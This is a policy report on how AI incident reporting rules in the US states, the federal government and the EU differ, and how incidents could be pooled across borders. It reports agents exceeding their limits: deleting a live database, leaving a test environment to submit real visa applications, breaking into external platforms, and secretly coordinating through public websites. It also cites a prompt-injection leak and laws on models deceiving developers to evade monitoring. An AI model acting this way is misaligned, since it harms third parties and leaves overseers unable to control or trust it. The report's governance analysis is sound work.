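# Learning across borders when AI incidents fall under different national reporting regimes

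## How an AI incident in one country can teach people in another

In an incident report, the people involved in something that went wrong, or nearly did, describe it to someone who can act on it. Airlines and nuclear plants have filed such reports for decades, while AI companies are newer to it. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025), only China and the European Union had reporting mandates in July 2025 for general-purpose AI (models that people put to many uses, such as those behind chatbots and coding agents). California and New York have since passed their own laws.

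Incident reports are needed because developers can test a model only for the failures they foresee, and the public then uses it in ways nobody foresaw. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) told the state's governor that even perfectly designed safety policies will let some serious harms through. Countries need to learn from those harms, preferably before they happen again at home.

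Liam Donaldson, who chaired the World Health Organization's patient safety alliance, described what success would look like in his foreword to Leape and Abookire's *WHO Draft Guidelines for Adverse Event Reporting and Learning Systems* (2005). If an engineer checking a jet before take-off found that an essential orange wire had frayed in a way ordinary wear did not explain, Donaldson thought engineers would probably be inspecting most similar engines in the world within days. He asked when health care would pass the same test.

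Learning from incidents in other countries should be easier in AI than in medicine. Hospitals in different countries have different staff and only roughly similar equipment, but two firms in different countries may run the same model. A flaw in that model is then present at both firms, and the developer's fix can reach both at once. However, the failures surface one at a time and under different laws, so three regulators may each hold one report of the same flaw, and each may take it for a fluke.

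The developer may hear from customers everywhere and could learn from incidents alone, but *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that developers have poor incentives to share some of their findings, and outsiders cannot check an analysis they never see. The developer may also lack information. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues note in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) that the signs of a failure can be scattered among cloud providers, partner companies and the firms that build products on a model. Reporting laws do little to combine this information. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that eight of the twenty, including Canada and Switzerland, impose no duty to report serious incidents from general-purpose AI. Where a duty exists, it requires a single company or public body to report on its own system,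 and no law in the survey requires anyone to combine reports across providers.

### Incidents, hazards and near misses

Most discussions start from the definitions of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy states. Perset and Aranda (2024) set these out in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*. Something counts as an AI incident if the way people develop or use an AI system, or a malfunction in it, leads directly or indirectly to one of four kinds of harm:

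- injury to people or damage to their health, including mental health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of the laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment, with financial loss counting as harm to property.

The OECD defines an AI hazard as an event or circumstance that "could plausibly lead" to an AI incident. The definition therefore covers near misses, as well as dangers that have not yet come close to harming anyone, such as a weakness in a system's design.

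*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of AI agent failures, includes two cases from 2025 that illustrate the difference between an incident and a hazard. In July, a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database despite repeated instructions to change nothing, which is an incident. If a permission check had stopped the agent at the last moment, it would have been a near miss. In June, researchers demonstrated that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak data. This was a hazard because nobody documented harm to a customer.

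Definitions of an AI incident vary. The AI Incident Database, a public collection that relies largely on news stories, counts both harm and near harm as incidents, as do Wei and Heim. The laws of the United States, the European Union and China each narrow the term differently, so an event may be reportable in one country but not in another.

Whether a reporting system counts near misses matters a good deal because they are so common. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and under 1% did major harm, and an estimate that near misses may be up to 300 times as common as harmful events. A system that records only harmful events loses most of this evidence. One weakness in the argument is that people assume near misses and real injuries have the same underlying causes, which Leape and Abookire concede nobody had proved. Sidhu and colleagues found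 no widely adopted system for tracking AI near misses, which makes the question hard to study in this field.

### Learning and accountability

Incident reports serve two purposes, learning and accountability. Learning means finding out why an incident happened in order to prevent similar ones. Accountability means making whoever was responsible fix the fault, and punishing them where the law provides for it.

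Learning and accountability conflict because both depend on the same document. An engineer who writes frankly about what her team overlooked helps the next team but also creates evidence against her employer. Leape and Abookire describe how this conflict shapes health authorities' reporting systems. Systems meant for learning are usually voluntary, accept a wide range of events and work best when they keep reports confidential, while those meant for accountability are usually compulsory, cover a short list of grave events and threaten penalties. Hospitals that get no answer to their reports, and seldom hear what investigators found, come to see such systems as "all risk and no gain" and file few reports.

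Wei and Heim found that few systems in nine safety-critical US industries pursue both goals. Aviation separates them. NASA, which does not regulate airlines, runs a confidential reporting system for aviation staff, and the regulator generally may not use the reports for enforcement. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975. Voluntary reporting does not always attract wide participation, however. The railways copied the arrangement, with NASA again in charge, but only 23 of some 800 American railway companies joined.

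Mandatory reporting may also reduce harm. One study that Wei and Heim cite found that consumer complaints of identity theft fell by about 10% where companies had to report data breaches to state attorneys general, possibly because the duty deterred careless practice. The same study found that in states that exempted breaches of encrypted data, companies did not report thefts even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key.

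Leape and Abookire think people can and should also learn from an accountability system, provided that the agency investigates and shares what it finds. In the Netherlands, hospitals had to report events that caused death or permanent impairment, and reported the rest voluntarily. Someone whose report crosses a border has more to fear, because a second government with its own penalties may read it. One possible answer is a safe harbour, a legal promise not to use a candid report against the reporter.

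### From the event to the lesson

A hypothetical case in the WHO guidelines shows what is lost when an incident report stays inside one hospital. Someone in an intensive care unit connects an oxygen tube to a patient's intravenous line, and air enters the bloodstream. The hospital finds that the connectors look alike, that a colleague had left the tube hanging after an earlier treatment, and that the lights were dim. Acting alone, it orders staff to label all tubing, which the guidelines call a weak and cumbersome remedy. An outside body that had collected similar cases could require manufacturers to make connectors that do not fit each other.

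For an AI failure to produce that kind of remedy in another country, six things have to happen in turn.

1. Someone notices. Automatic monitoring does not catch everything: in a study of generative AI cloud services that Sidhu and colleagues cite, people rather than monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents.
2. Someone reports it. Here industries differ enormously. Reporting systems in health care detect 7–15% of adverse events, according to WHO's *Patient Safety Incident Reporting and Learning Systems* (2020), while American aviation captures an estimated 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. For AI no comparable figure exists. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which gathered apparent AI misbehaviour from users' posts on the social network X, concluded that the true rate is almost certainly higher than its data suggest, and that nobody can say by how much without the developers'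 internal monitoring data.
3. Someone investigates. The first report seldom settles the cause, and volume gets in the way: one large English hospital produces 30,000 reports a year. With AI the evidence consists largely of activity logs and records of what the system had permission to do, which the developer or the firm using the model holds.
4. The investigators describe the failure in terms that strangers can use. Some classification schemes sort incidents by cause and others by the harm done. A foreign engineer who learns only that an agent caused "harm to property" has nothing to fix.
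5. Someone sends the description abroad, to a person with the authority or the technical access to use it.
6. That person changes a system. Alerts, new guidelines and one-off training are the usual response, and WHO warns that other high-risk industries have found all of them relatively weak. The equivalent of the incompatible connector would be to take away an agent's ability to delete a live database, instead of telling it not to.

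Health care has most often fallen short at the last step. Donaldson judged in the 2020 report that reporting systems had done best at following trends and spotting new risks, and that turning reports into regular, usable lessons had proved much harder.

The OECD has worked mainly on the fourth step. In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) proposed 29 shared criteria for describing an incident, seven of them mandatory, so that policymakers could learn from harms elsewhere. They urged countries to agree on a format before building national schemes, since aligning the schemes afterwards would cost more.

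### How much pooling helps: an illustration

Some simple arithmetic gives a sense of what divided reporting costs. Suppose that one flaw in a widely used model causes six harmful events a year on average, two under each of three reporting regimes, and that analysts need three reports within a year to recognise a pattern. These numbers are an illustration and describe no real system. If the events happen independently of one another, the yearly count follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for events that occur at random at a steady average rate. With an average of λ reports a year, the probability of receiving at least three is

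1 − e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2)

where the terms in the last bracket account for the years with no reports, one report and two.

We first assume that people report everything. A regulator who sees only one regime's reports has λ = 2 and recognises the pattern with probability 0.32. The probability that at least one of the three regulators recognises it is 1 − 0.68³, or 0.69. If they pool all their reports, λ becomes 6 and the probability rises to 0.94.

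Two kinds of cooperation produce that rise. If regulators keep their reports private but warn each other as soon as they find a pattern, the figure rises from 0.32 to 0.69. It reaches 0.94 only if they also share the reports, because in some years no single regulator has the three reports needed to find a pattern, although together they have enough.

If people report only a fifth of the events, the pool's λ drops to 1.2 and its chance of revealing the pattern falls to 0.12. A single regulator that hears about every event in its own country would have a better chance.

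| Share of events that people report | One regime alone | At least one of three regimes | All three pooled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 0.32 | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| 60% | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| 20% | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.12 |

Pooling raises the odds in every row, but under-reporting can lower them by more. A pool that misses 40% of events performs about as well as three separate regimes that miss none. A sharing agreement could therefore do net harm if the prospect of foreign readers deterred enough reporters.

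A reporting rate of one fifth is higher than the 7–15% that WHO gives for health care, at which the pooled probability would lie between 0.01 and 0.06. At aviation's 91% for wildlife collisions, it would be 0.91. Requiring three reports matters just as much as the reporting rate. Donaldson's engineer needed only one frayed wire, because he understood what he was looking at. Good investigation can make up for a lot of underreporting. If a single well-investigated report were enough here, the pooled probability of catching the flaw would be 0.70 instead of 0.12, even with only a fifth of events reported.

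The calculation assumes that events are split equally among the three regimes. If one regime had four events a year and the others had one each, the chance that at least one regulator would find the pattern on its own would rise from 0.69 to 0.80, so pooling would add less overall. The two smaller regimes would gain the most from pooling, because each would have only a 0.08 chance of finding the pattern alone.

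The assumption that incidents are independent is more doubtful. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) cautions that a single product can generate many of the incidents in its collection of 1,331 cases involving children. One faulty update might cause a dozen failures in a week and then none for a year, a pattern the Poisson formula does not describe. The fifth of incidents that people report is also unlikely to be a random sample. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) reports that public databases rely on media coverage and over-represent large, English-speaking AI companies. Whole countries could therefore be missing from the pool even if it contains many incidents.

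The arithmetic also works only if analysts can tell which reports belong together. They have to link separate events that share a cause, and avoid counting one event three times because three regimes received a report of it. Even removing duplicates takes work. Kumar and colleagues started with 602 candidate records, compared identifiers, sources, dates and titles, and had a curator review every proposed match. This removed 115 duplicates and left 487 records. They point out that duplicates can't be used to work out how many events nobody disclosed.

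## Deciding what to report in the United States

People in other countries can learn from an official report only if someone at the company involved decides to write one. In the United States, home to most of the leading developers, both state and federal rules affect that decision. Three states require reporting, but mostly for events that kill or injure people or cause damage on an enormous scale. The federal government wants reports of many more events, including some that harm nobody, but no federal statute clearly requires companies to provide them.

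### Who has to report under state law

California legislated first, and its SB 53 has applied since January 2026 (full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027.

The three laws share most of their wording, partly because of a late compromise in New York. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the legislature's bill or replace its whole text with California's. She and the bill's sponsor agreed on a version that adopted much of the California law and kept several of New York's own provisions. Hochul signed it on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The Illinois governor signed that state's law on 6 July, according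 to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)*.

In all three states the duty to report falls on frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. A hospital or bank that only uses such a model has no duty to report, even if its staff are the first to see a failure. They may still file a report as members of the public. The state agencies must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review reports from anyone else.

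All frontier developers have the same duty to report, but only large ones, those with annual revenue above $500 million including affiliates, can be fined for failing to do so. The maximum fine in California is $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois allow up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

### What counts as a critical safety incident

The three laws use the same four categories. A critical safety incident is any of these:

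1. Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights (the trained numbers that make up the model), alters them or steals them without authorisation, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

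The laws define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must be doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

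These thresholds are high. If thieves copied a model's weights and nobody was hurt, the developer would not have to report the theft under the first category, although the thieves could then run the model in any country without its safeguards. On the most natural reading of the second category, an autonomous cyberattack that cost its victims $900 million and injured nobody would not meet the threshold either.

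The fourth category is the only one that requires no harm, which makes it the closest thing in state law to a duty to report near misses. It is still narrow, because the model has to deceive its developer, not just a customer. The developer also makes the first judgement on whether the deception shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. The exception for tests is sensible, since researchers routinely provoke models into deception and would otherwise have to report their own successful experiments. However, it would not cover a model that deceived its developer during an evaluation of, for example, its programming skills.

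New York's legislators originally wanted broader reporting. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes a bill that would have required developers to report several kinds of event that gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody was injured. These included a model autonomously doing something no user had requested, the theft or escape of model weights, and the critical failure of technical or administrative controls. The final law replaced this list with California's, which spared companies a second definition but meant that both states would miss the same events.

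### Deadlines, recipients and secrecy

| | California | New York | Illinois |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days from discovering the incident | 72 hours from determining that it occurred, or from learning enough for a reasonable belief that it did | 72 hours from learning enough for a reasonable belief that it occurred |
| Imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
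| Recipient of ordinary reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General |
| First annual summary | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 | By 1 January 2029 |

Suppose engineers find logs on a Monday that strongly suggest a critical safety incident, and the company's lawyers confirm it two weeks later. In New York and Illinois, the report would be due that Thursday. California's 15-day deadline would also run from that Monday if finding the logs counts as discovering the incident. But the company could argue that it discovered the incident only when the lawyers confirmed it, which would make the report due 29 days after the engineers found the logs. That argument would be much harder to make in New York or Illinois.

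None of these deadlines starts when the incident happens. Hoefer (2026) reports in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026, and that the company did not detect it until late September. Even if the tip had been a critical safety incident, those two months would not have counted towards any state's deadline. A developer that monitors its models poorly can therefore take longer to report an incident than one that monitors them closely.

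The 24-hour notice for imminent danger goes to whichever authority is appropriate for the incident, such as the police or a public safety agency. That authority may not be the office that receives ordinary reports, so one emergency could require two filings in the same state.

The reports can be very short. Each statute requires the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies and a "short and plain statement" describing it, and the state's form must also cover whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of the model. The statutes do not require the model's version, the cause of the failure or the remedy, although an agency could add questions to its form. Without the version or the cause, an engineer elsewhere would struggle to tell whether two reports describe the same flaw. Developers may amend a report when they learn more but do not have to. The New York State Senate's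 *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) lets the new office consider requiring further information after an incident, which could supply some of the missing details.

All three states exempt the reports from their public records laws, so a journalist or competitor cannot demand a copy. This is much weaker than a safe harbour, because officials can still use a report against the company that filed it. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires the developer to send its report to the Attorney General, who also has the exclusive power to sue for penalties. The exemptions also might not cover a voluntary report of a near miss, because they protect reports "of a critical safety incident".

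Outsiders get an annual summary, which the agencies send to the governor and legislators. The information is anonymised and aggregated, and the summary leaves out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. If a developer reported an incident to New York and Illinois in mid-January 2027, it could first appear in a summary almost one year later in New York and almost two years later in Illinois. Even then, a reader abroad might learn that an incident of a certain type had occurred without learning which model was involved.

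### What the federal government asks for

Federal agencies require reports in particular industries, including on crashes of automated vehicles and harm from medical devices, but there is no such duty for AI in general. In *AI Goes Off Script*, Fischer and Presta (2026) found that no federal law clearly requires companies to report cases where their agents break out of test environments.

Several companies reported such breakouts in the summer of 2026, and in October the federal government responded twice within about a week. After Anthropic disclosed a set of unintended actions by its models, the White House's new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers to disclose any incident with their models immediately and to remedy any harm without delay. (The administration has called AI "super intelligence", or SI, since September.) At its first formal meeting a few days later,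 Hoefer recounts, the task force assigned Emil Michael, who oversees research and engineering at the Department of War, to work out how companies would tell federal officials about breaches, hacks and other incidents.

A day later, three agencies published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026): NIST (the National Institute of Standards and Technology), CISA (the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency) and the NSA (National Security Agency). The document contains ten practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable AI agents on long tasks with little human supervision. Three of the ten concern reporting: coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. All are voluntary. In *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, Johnson (2026) called the document the government's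 most detailed cybersecurity guidance on securing the closed environments in which companies test models.

The agencies define a control incident as an occurrence in which one or more AI agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures their operator imposed, explicitly or implicitly, to define the task or ensure human oversight. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take it. If an agent obeys a command that someone hid in a web page, the agencies treat the agent as instructed, and so do not regard its action as the primary cause of a control incident.

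The same guidance defines a near miss as an occurrence that did not result in a control incident but presented a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one. This definition is narrower than the OECD's idea of a hazard because it requires that something has occurred.

Under the definition of a control incident, the agent's actions "may or may not affect an external party". Control incidents differ from cybersecurity incidents, in which an information system is the target, because the AI system is the source of the problem and may never affect anyone else's computers. The agencies' examples include agents that operate physical machinery in unauthorised ways, contact outsiders or make unauthorised payments.

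There is a good argument for counting incidents that hurt no outsider. Once an agent has got past a restriction, the harm depends largely on what is on the other side, which may be an empty test server or a hospital's records. The same restriction failed in either case, and the developer can repair it after a harmless incident without waiting for a harmful one. The guidance tells developers to design their security expecting agents to "frequently" find and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities, so harmless cases should be common. Hoefer adds that a collection of them could show which safeguards catch failures and which alarming behaviours seldom lead to harm.

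The word "significant" is hard to apply consistently. The agencies list severity scores among the areas for future work and meanwhile ask each organisation to set its own indicators, criteria and scoring. Two developers could therefore classify the same behaviour differently, so comparisons of their counts would be unreliable.

The NSA (2026) added to the uncertainty in its announcement four days later, which described control incidents as significant actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent. A company that read only the announcement might not report an agent that broke its restrictions inside a sealed test environment, which the full definition clearly covers. The full definition is the better guide because the three agencies wrote it for developers to apply.

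### One event under both sets of rules

One of the unintended actions that Anthropic disclosed in October shows how much the state and federal rules differ. The company had asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. Hoefer reports that the model filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August 2026. The department processed none of them and said nobody had compromised its systems.

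Under the federal guidance, this looks like a control incident. The model left the practice environment that defined its task when it used the live website, which nobody had told it to do. Someone could dispute whether 20 incomplete forms are "significant", but the lack of damage does not settle the matter.

The state laws, by contrast, would not have required Anthropic to report the incident, though it told the government anyway. No one stole the model's weights, no catastrophe followed and no one was injured, which rules out the first three categories. The fourth doesn't apply either, because nothing in the account suggests that the model deceived Anthropic, or that the applications showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Only California's law was in force at the time, but the result would be the same under the other two.

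Small changes to the facts would alter these answers:

| What happens | Federal guidance | State laws |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model submits the real form, as it did | Control incident, if significant | Below the threshold |
| A network filter stops the submission at the last moment | Near miss | Below the threshold |
| The model also falsifies its activity log to hide the submission from its developer | Control incident | Reportable if the deception shows materially increased catastrophic risk |
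| An attacker's hidden command sends the model to the live website | Probably a cybersecurity incident instead | Below the threshold |
| The submission leads to someone's bodily injury | Control incident | Reportable if it counts as loss of control |

Much more serious events have also fallen below the state thresholds. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from an AI governance think tank, notes that Californian officials said no report to them was required when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Fischer and Presta judge that, by the end of November, no breakout had clearly met the three states' shared definition. California's first annual summary may therefore contain very little about the year's best-known AI failures.

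GovAI recommends that legislators extend compulsory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. One reason to include training is that the state laws define a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10²⁶ operations, so a developer could argue that a model still partway to that total is not yet covered. GovAI also recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious events, and trials of safe harbours to encourage early, candid reports.

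The main objection to a lower threshold is that it would produce too many reports. Johnson reports that many researchers at the companies thought hundreds or even thousands of escapes from test environments might have happened over the summer. A state office that received a full report on each would need staff to read them, and the few most important reports could sit unread. A short standard form for near misses, with a full investigation only for the most serious, would reduce that problem. It would not help with events that companies never detect, and the researchers' figures are guesses because monitoring was poor.

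### The federal process by December 2026

The task force's demand for "immediate" disclosure is not yet a settled duty. In October, Michael was assigned to design a process, and on 30 November Fischer and Presta wrote that American reporting requirements still rested largely on state rules, with companies deciding how, when and what to report. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia have signed a White House accord that commits them to four layers of controls and audits. As Fischer and Presta describe it, the accord is a promise by the companies and sets no reporting deadline.

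NIST is still working on the details. It held a workshop for more than 400 participants in May and published the findings in November. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists incident information sharing among the areas for future work, along with clarifying the responsibilities of a model's developers, deployers and users. Slides from the workshop, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), distinguish two activities that the task force's demand combines. Information sharing is a continuing exchange among companies, researchers and governments for learning, while incident reporting is a formal notice to a designated authority about a qualifying event. The federal government has asked for both but has not yet stated clearly which events qualify for reporting.

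If the federal government adopts a reporting standard, the states' laws allow it to replace their own. California and New York may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to theirs, and a developer can then choose to follow that instead. Illinois must designate any that qualify, but it also requires the federal document to include independent audits. New York requires developers to send it a copy of every critical safety incident report they submit to federal authorities under this arrangement.

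Because guidance documents are eligible, this route could make voluntary federal practices binding. A developer that declared it would follow a designated document and then failed to would violate state law. The October practices could qualify only if a state decided that their reporting standards were at least as strict as its own, which is doubtful while the practices leave so much to each company's judgement.

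### Sending a report to a foreign authority

None of these American rules sets up a procedure for sending an incident report to another country. California's Office of Emergency Services and Attorney General may send reports to the state legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. Illinois has an equivalent list. Neither list includes a foreign regulator. Both states also tell officials to "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security before sending a report even to a listed recipient.

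New York's wording is looser. Its office may, at its discretion, transmit reports to "other governmental entities", a phrase the law does not define. An official who wanted to warn the European Commission could argue that it qualifies, especially as the law gives the need to coordinate with other agencies as a reason to share. But the official would have no instructions for doing so and no way to keep the report secret once it arrived, because New York's public records law, which exempts transmitted reports, does not bind foreign governments.

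A report could also go through the federal government, since all three states allow their officials to share reports with it. The state laws do not address what federal officials may then do with those reports. The channels in the October practices lead to NIST, the NSA and CISA. Foreign companies may be wary of using these channels because all three agencies are American and the NSA is an intelligence service.

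The developer has more freedom. The state exemptions restrict what the public can obtain from officials, but they do not stop a company from sending its own account overseas. The federal practice of coordinating with affected parties would sometimes call for this, because the victim may be abroad. When one of OpenAI's agents breached an Australian government portal for health statistics, the company took a month after discovering the breach to tell the government, and then wrote to a general public inbox.

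Employees have less freedom than their employers to choose whom they tell. SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA, protects certain safety staff who disclose a catastrophic danger to the state Attorney General, a federal authority or a suitable colleague. Staff who warned a foreign regulator directly would need protection under another law.

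## Deciding what to report in the European Union

The European Union has one AI law for all 27 member states, but a company deciding whether to report an incident has to work out which of two duties applies. Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report to national authorities, while Article 55 requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report to the AI Office. Both duties have a far lower damage threshold than the American state laws. Neither covers near misses, and for now only Article 55 has much practical effect.

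### Who reports to whom

A provider is whoever develops an AI system or model, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses the system in its work. Some systems are high-risk because they are safety components of regulated products such as lifts, and others because they are used in one of eight areas, including hiring, education, credit, policing and critical infrastructure.

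Article 73, as it stands in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority (the national body that enforces product rules) of the member state "where that incident occurred". This also applies to foreign companies that sell in the EU. But if a system sold in both Spain and Brazil kills someone in Brazil, the incident did not occur in a member state, so the provider can reasonably conclude that it does not have to report it.

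Deployers have their own duty to immediately inform the provider of a serious incident, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours. If the provider does not answer within 24 hours, the deployer takes over the provider's obligations. A bank that is the first to see a high-risk system fail must therefore report the failure, which the American state laws would not require.

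Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" to track and document serious incidents. They must report the relevant information and possible corrective measures "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, as appropriate, to national authorities.

The 2026 amendments created a third route. If one company or corporate group makes both a general-purpose model and a high-risk system based on it, it generally sends its Article 73 reports to the AI Office instead of a national authority. Exceptions include systems for critical infrastructure and regulated products. If OpenAI built a recruitment tool on its own model, it would report incidents to the AI Office, while a German firm that built a rival tool on the same model would report to national authorities, even if both tools failed for the same reason.

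### The four kinds of harm

Under Article 3(49), an incident involving an AI system, or a malfunction of one, is serious if it "directly or indirectly leads to" at least one of four kinds of harm. The list closely follows the OECD's definition of a serious AI incident. The Commission's draft adds detail to each kind of harm.

- "The death of a person, or serious harm to a person's health." Serious harm includes a temporary impairment of a bodily function, a stay in hospital and a serious psychological illness.
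- "A serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure." A disruption is irreversible if, for example, someone has to rebuild physical infrastructure, or if essential records are lost and nobody can reliably restore them.
- "The infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights." The draft's examples include a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity or gender.
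- "Serious harm to property or the environment." Damaged property must be unusable for its intended purpose, and the damage should exceed 5% of the purchase price.

Under the draft's interpretation, a wrecked machine that cost €20,000 could count as serious harm to property. California's threshold for property damage is more than $1 billion.

The incident also has to cause the harm. Under the Commission's "but for" test, this means the harm would not have happened, or probably would not have happened, without the incident. Indirect causes count, as when software misreads a scan and a doctor then chooses the wrong treatment. However, the draft excludes harm from unexpected user errors. This could lose useful lessons, because a user's error is sometimes the first sign of a bad design. In WHO's case of the oxygen tube connected to an intravenous line, the duty to report would depend on whether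 the maker could reasonably have foreseen the mistake.

The Commission's draft considerably narrows the category of fundamental rights. The Act requires only an infringement and does not say it must be "serious", but the draft would make infringements reportable only if they "significantly interfere with Charter-protected rights on a large scale". (The Charter is the EU's list of fundamental rights.) The Commission's reason is that authorities would otherwise receive many reports that call for no action. That concern is fair, but the legislators did not set this limit, and a court could reject it. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* raises a related doubt about whether people will judge seriousness in the same way. Judgments may well differ across 27 sets of national authorities.

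Near misses fall outside the definition because they have not "led to" harm. This fits poorly with one of the draft's aims, an early warning system that reveals "potentially harmful patterns". Providers of high-risk systems will have to monitor performance after sale, so they will probably collect some of the evidence on near misses, but they have no general duty to report it.

Alarming behaviour can also fall below the threshold. In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that a swarm of its agents had used several public websites, including a dormant German-language wiki, as a message board. *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line* (Hennis, 2026) compared the episode with the four kinds of harm and found an arguable case only for damage to property. OpenAI later said its disclosure practices needed to expand.

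Article 3(49) defines a serious incident only for AI systems, but Article 55 uses the term for models. The definition in Article 3(49) also omits cybersecurity breaches that cause none of the four harms. Fischer and Presta note that the Commission has said serious incidents include such breaches. Its guidance is not binding, however, so it is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face breach.

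### Deadlines, and which of them bind

Article 73 sets its reporting deadlines in days. For general-purpose models, the Act requires only that providers report "without undue delay". The specific deadlines come from the *Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary agreement for developers of these models.

| What happened | Article 73: high-risk systems | Code of Practice: models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
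| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or escape of model weights | No separate category | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental rights | 15 days | 15 days |

These are outer limits, and under Article 73 the provider must normally report as soon as it has established that the system caused the harm or is reasonably likely to have caused it. After a death, the provider must report as soon as it suspects that the system was the cause. A provider that needs more time can file an incomplete report first.

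Article 73 also sets a two-day deadline for a "widespread infringement". One form is an unlawful practice by a single operator that harms people's collective interests in at least three member states at once. Under the draft, the event must also be a serious incident. A provider could therefore have 15 days to report a biased recruitment tool that excluded candidates in one country, but two days if the tool excluded candidates in three.

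The deadlines under Article 73 start when the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the serious incident, while those under the Code start when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. If a developer read about a cyberattack in the news in March but learned only in June that the attackers had used its model, its five days under the Code would begin in June.

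Reports under the Code should also be more useful to an engineer elsewhere than the short statements that American state laws require. Signatories identify the model, describe the chain of events and analyse the root cause. They also include related patterns from their monitoring, such as data on near misses, which have few other routes into the European system. They update the AI Office at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and send a final report within 60 days afterwards. The Commission published a template for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*.

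Only the Act is binding law. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, describes the codes as having "limited legal effect" and creating no presumption of conformity. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, from act legal, overstates the force of the Code's incident commitments when it describes them as "binding obligations". Providers can demonstrate compliance by relying on an approved code or in another way, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. A signatory that took nine days to report a cybersecurity breach would miss the Code's deadline, but it would break the law only if the AI Office, and ultimately the courts, found that nine days was an undue delay.

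The draft guidance on Article 73 has even less force. The Act required the Commission to issue guidance by 2 August 2025. The Commission published its draft on 26 September and, according to Latham & Watkins (2025), took comments until 7 November. It still listed the guidance as in preparation when it proposed the 2026 amendments. Parts of the draft are unfinished, with "[…]" in place of examples, so companies should treat its finer points, such as the 5% rule, as provisional.

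### When Article 73 takes effect

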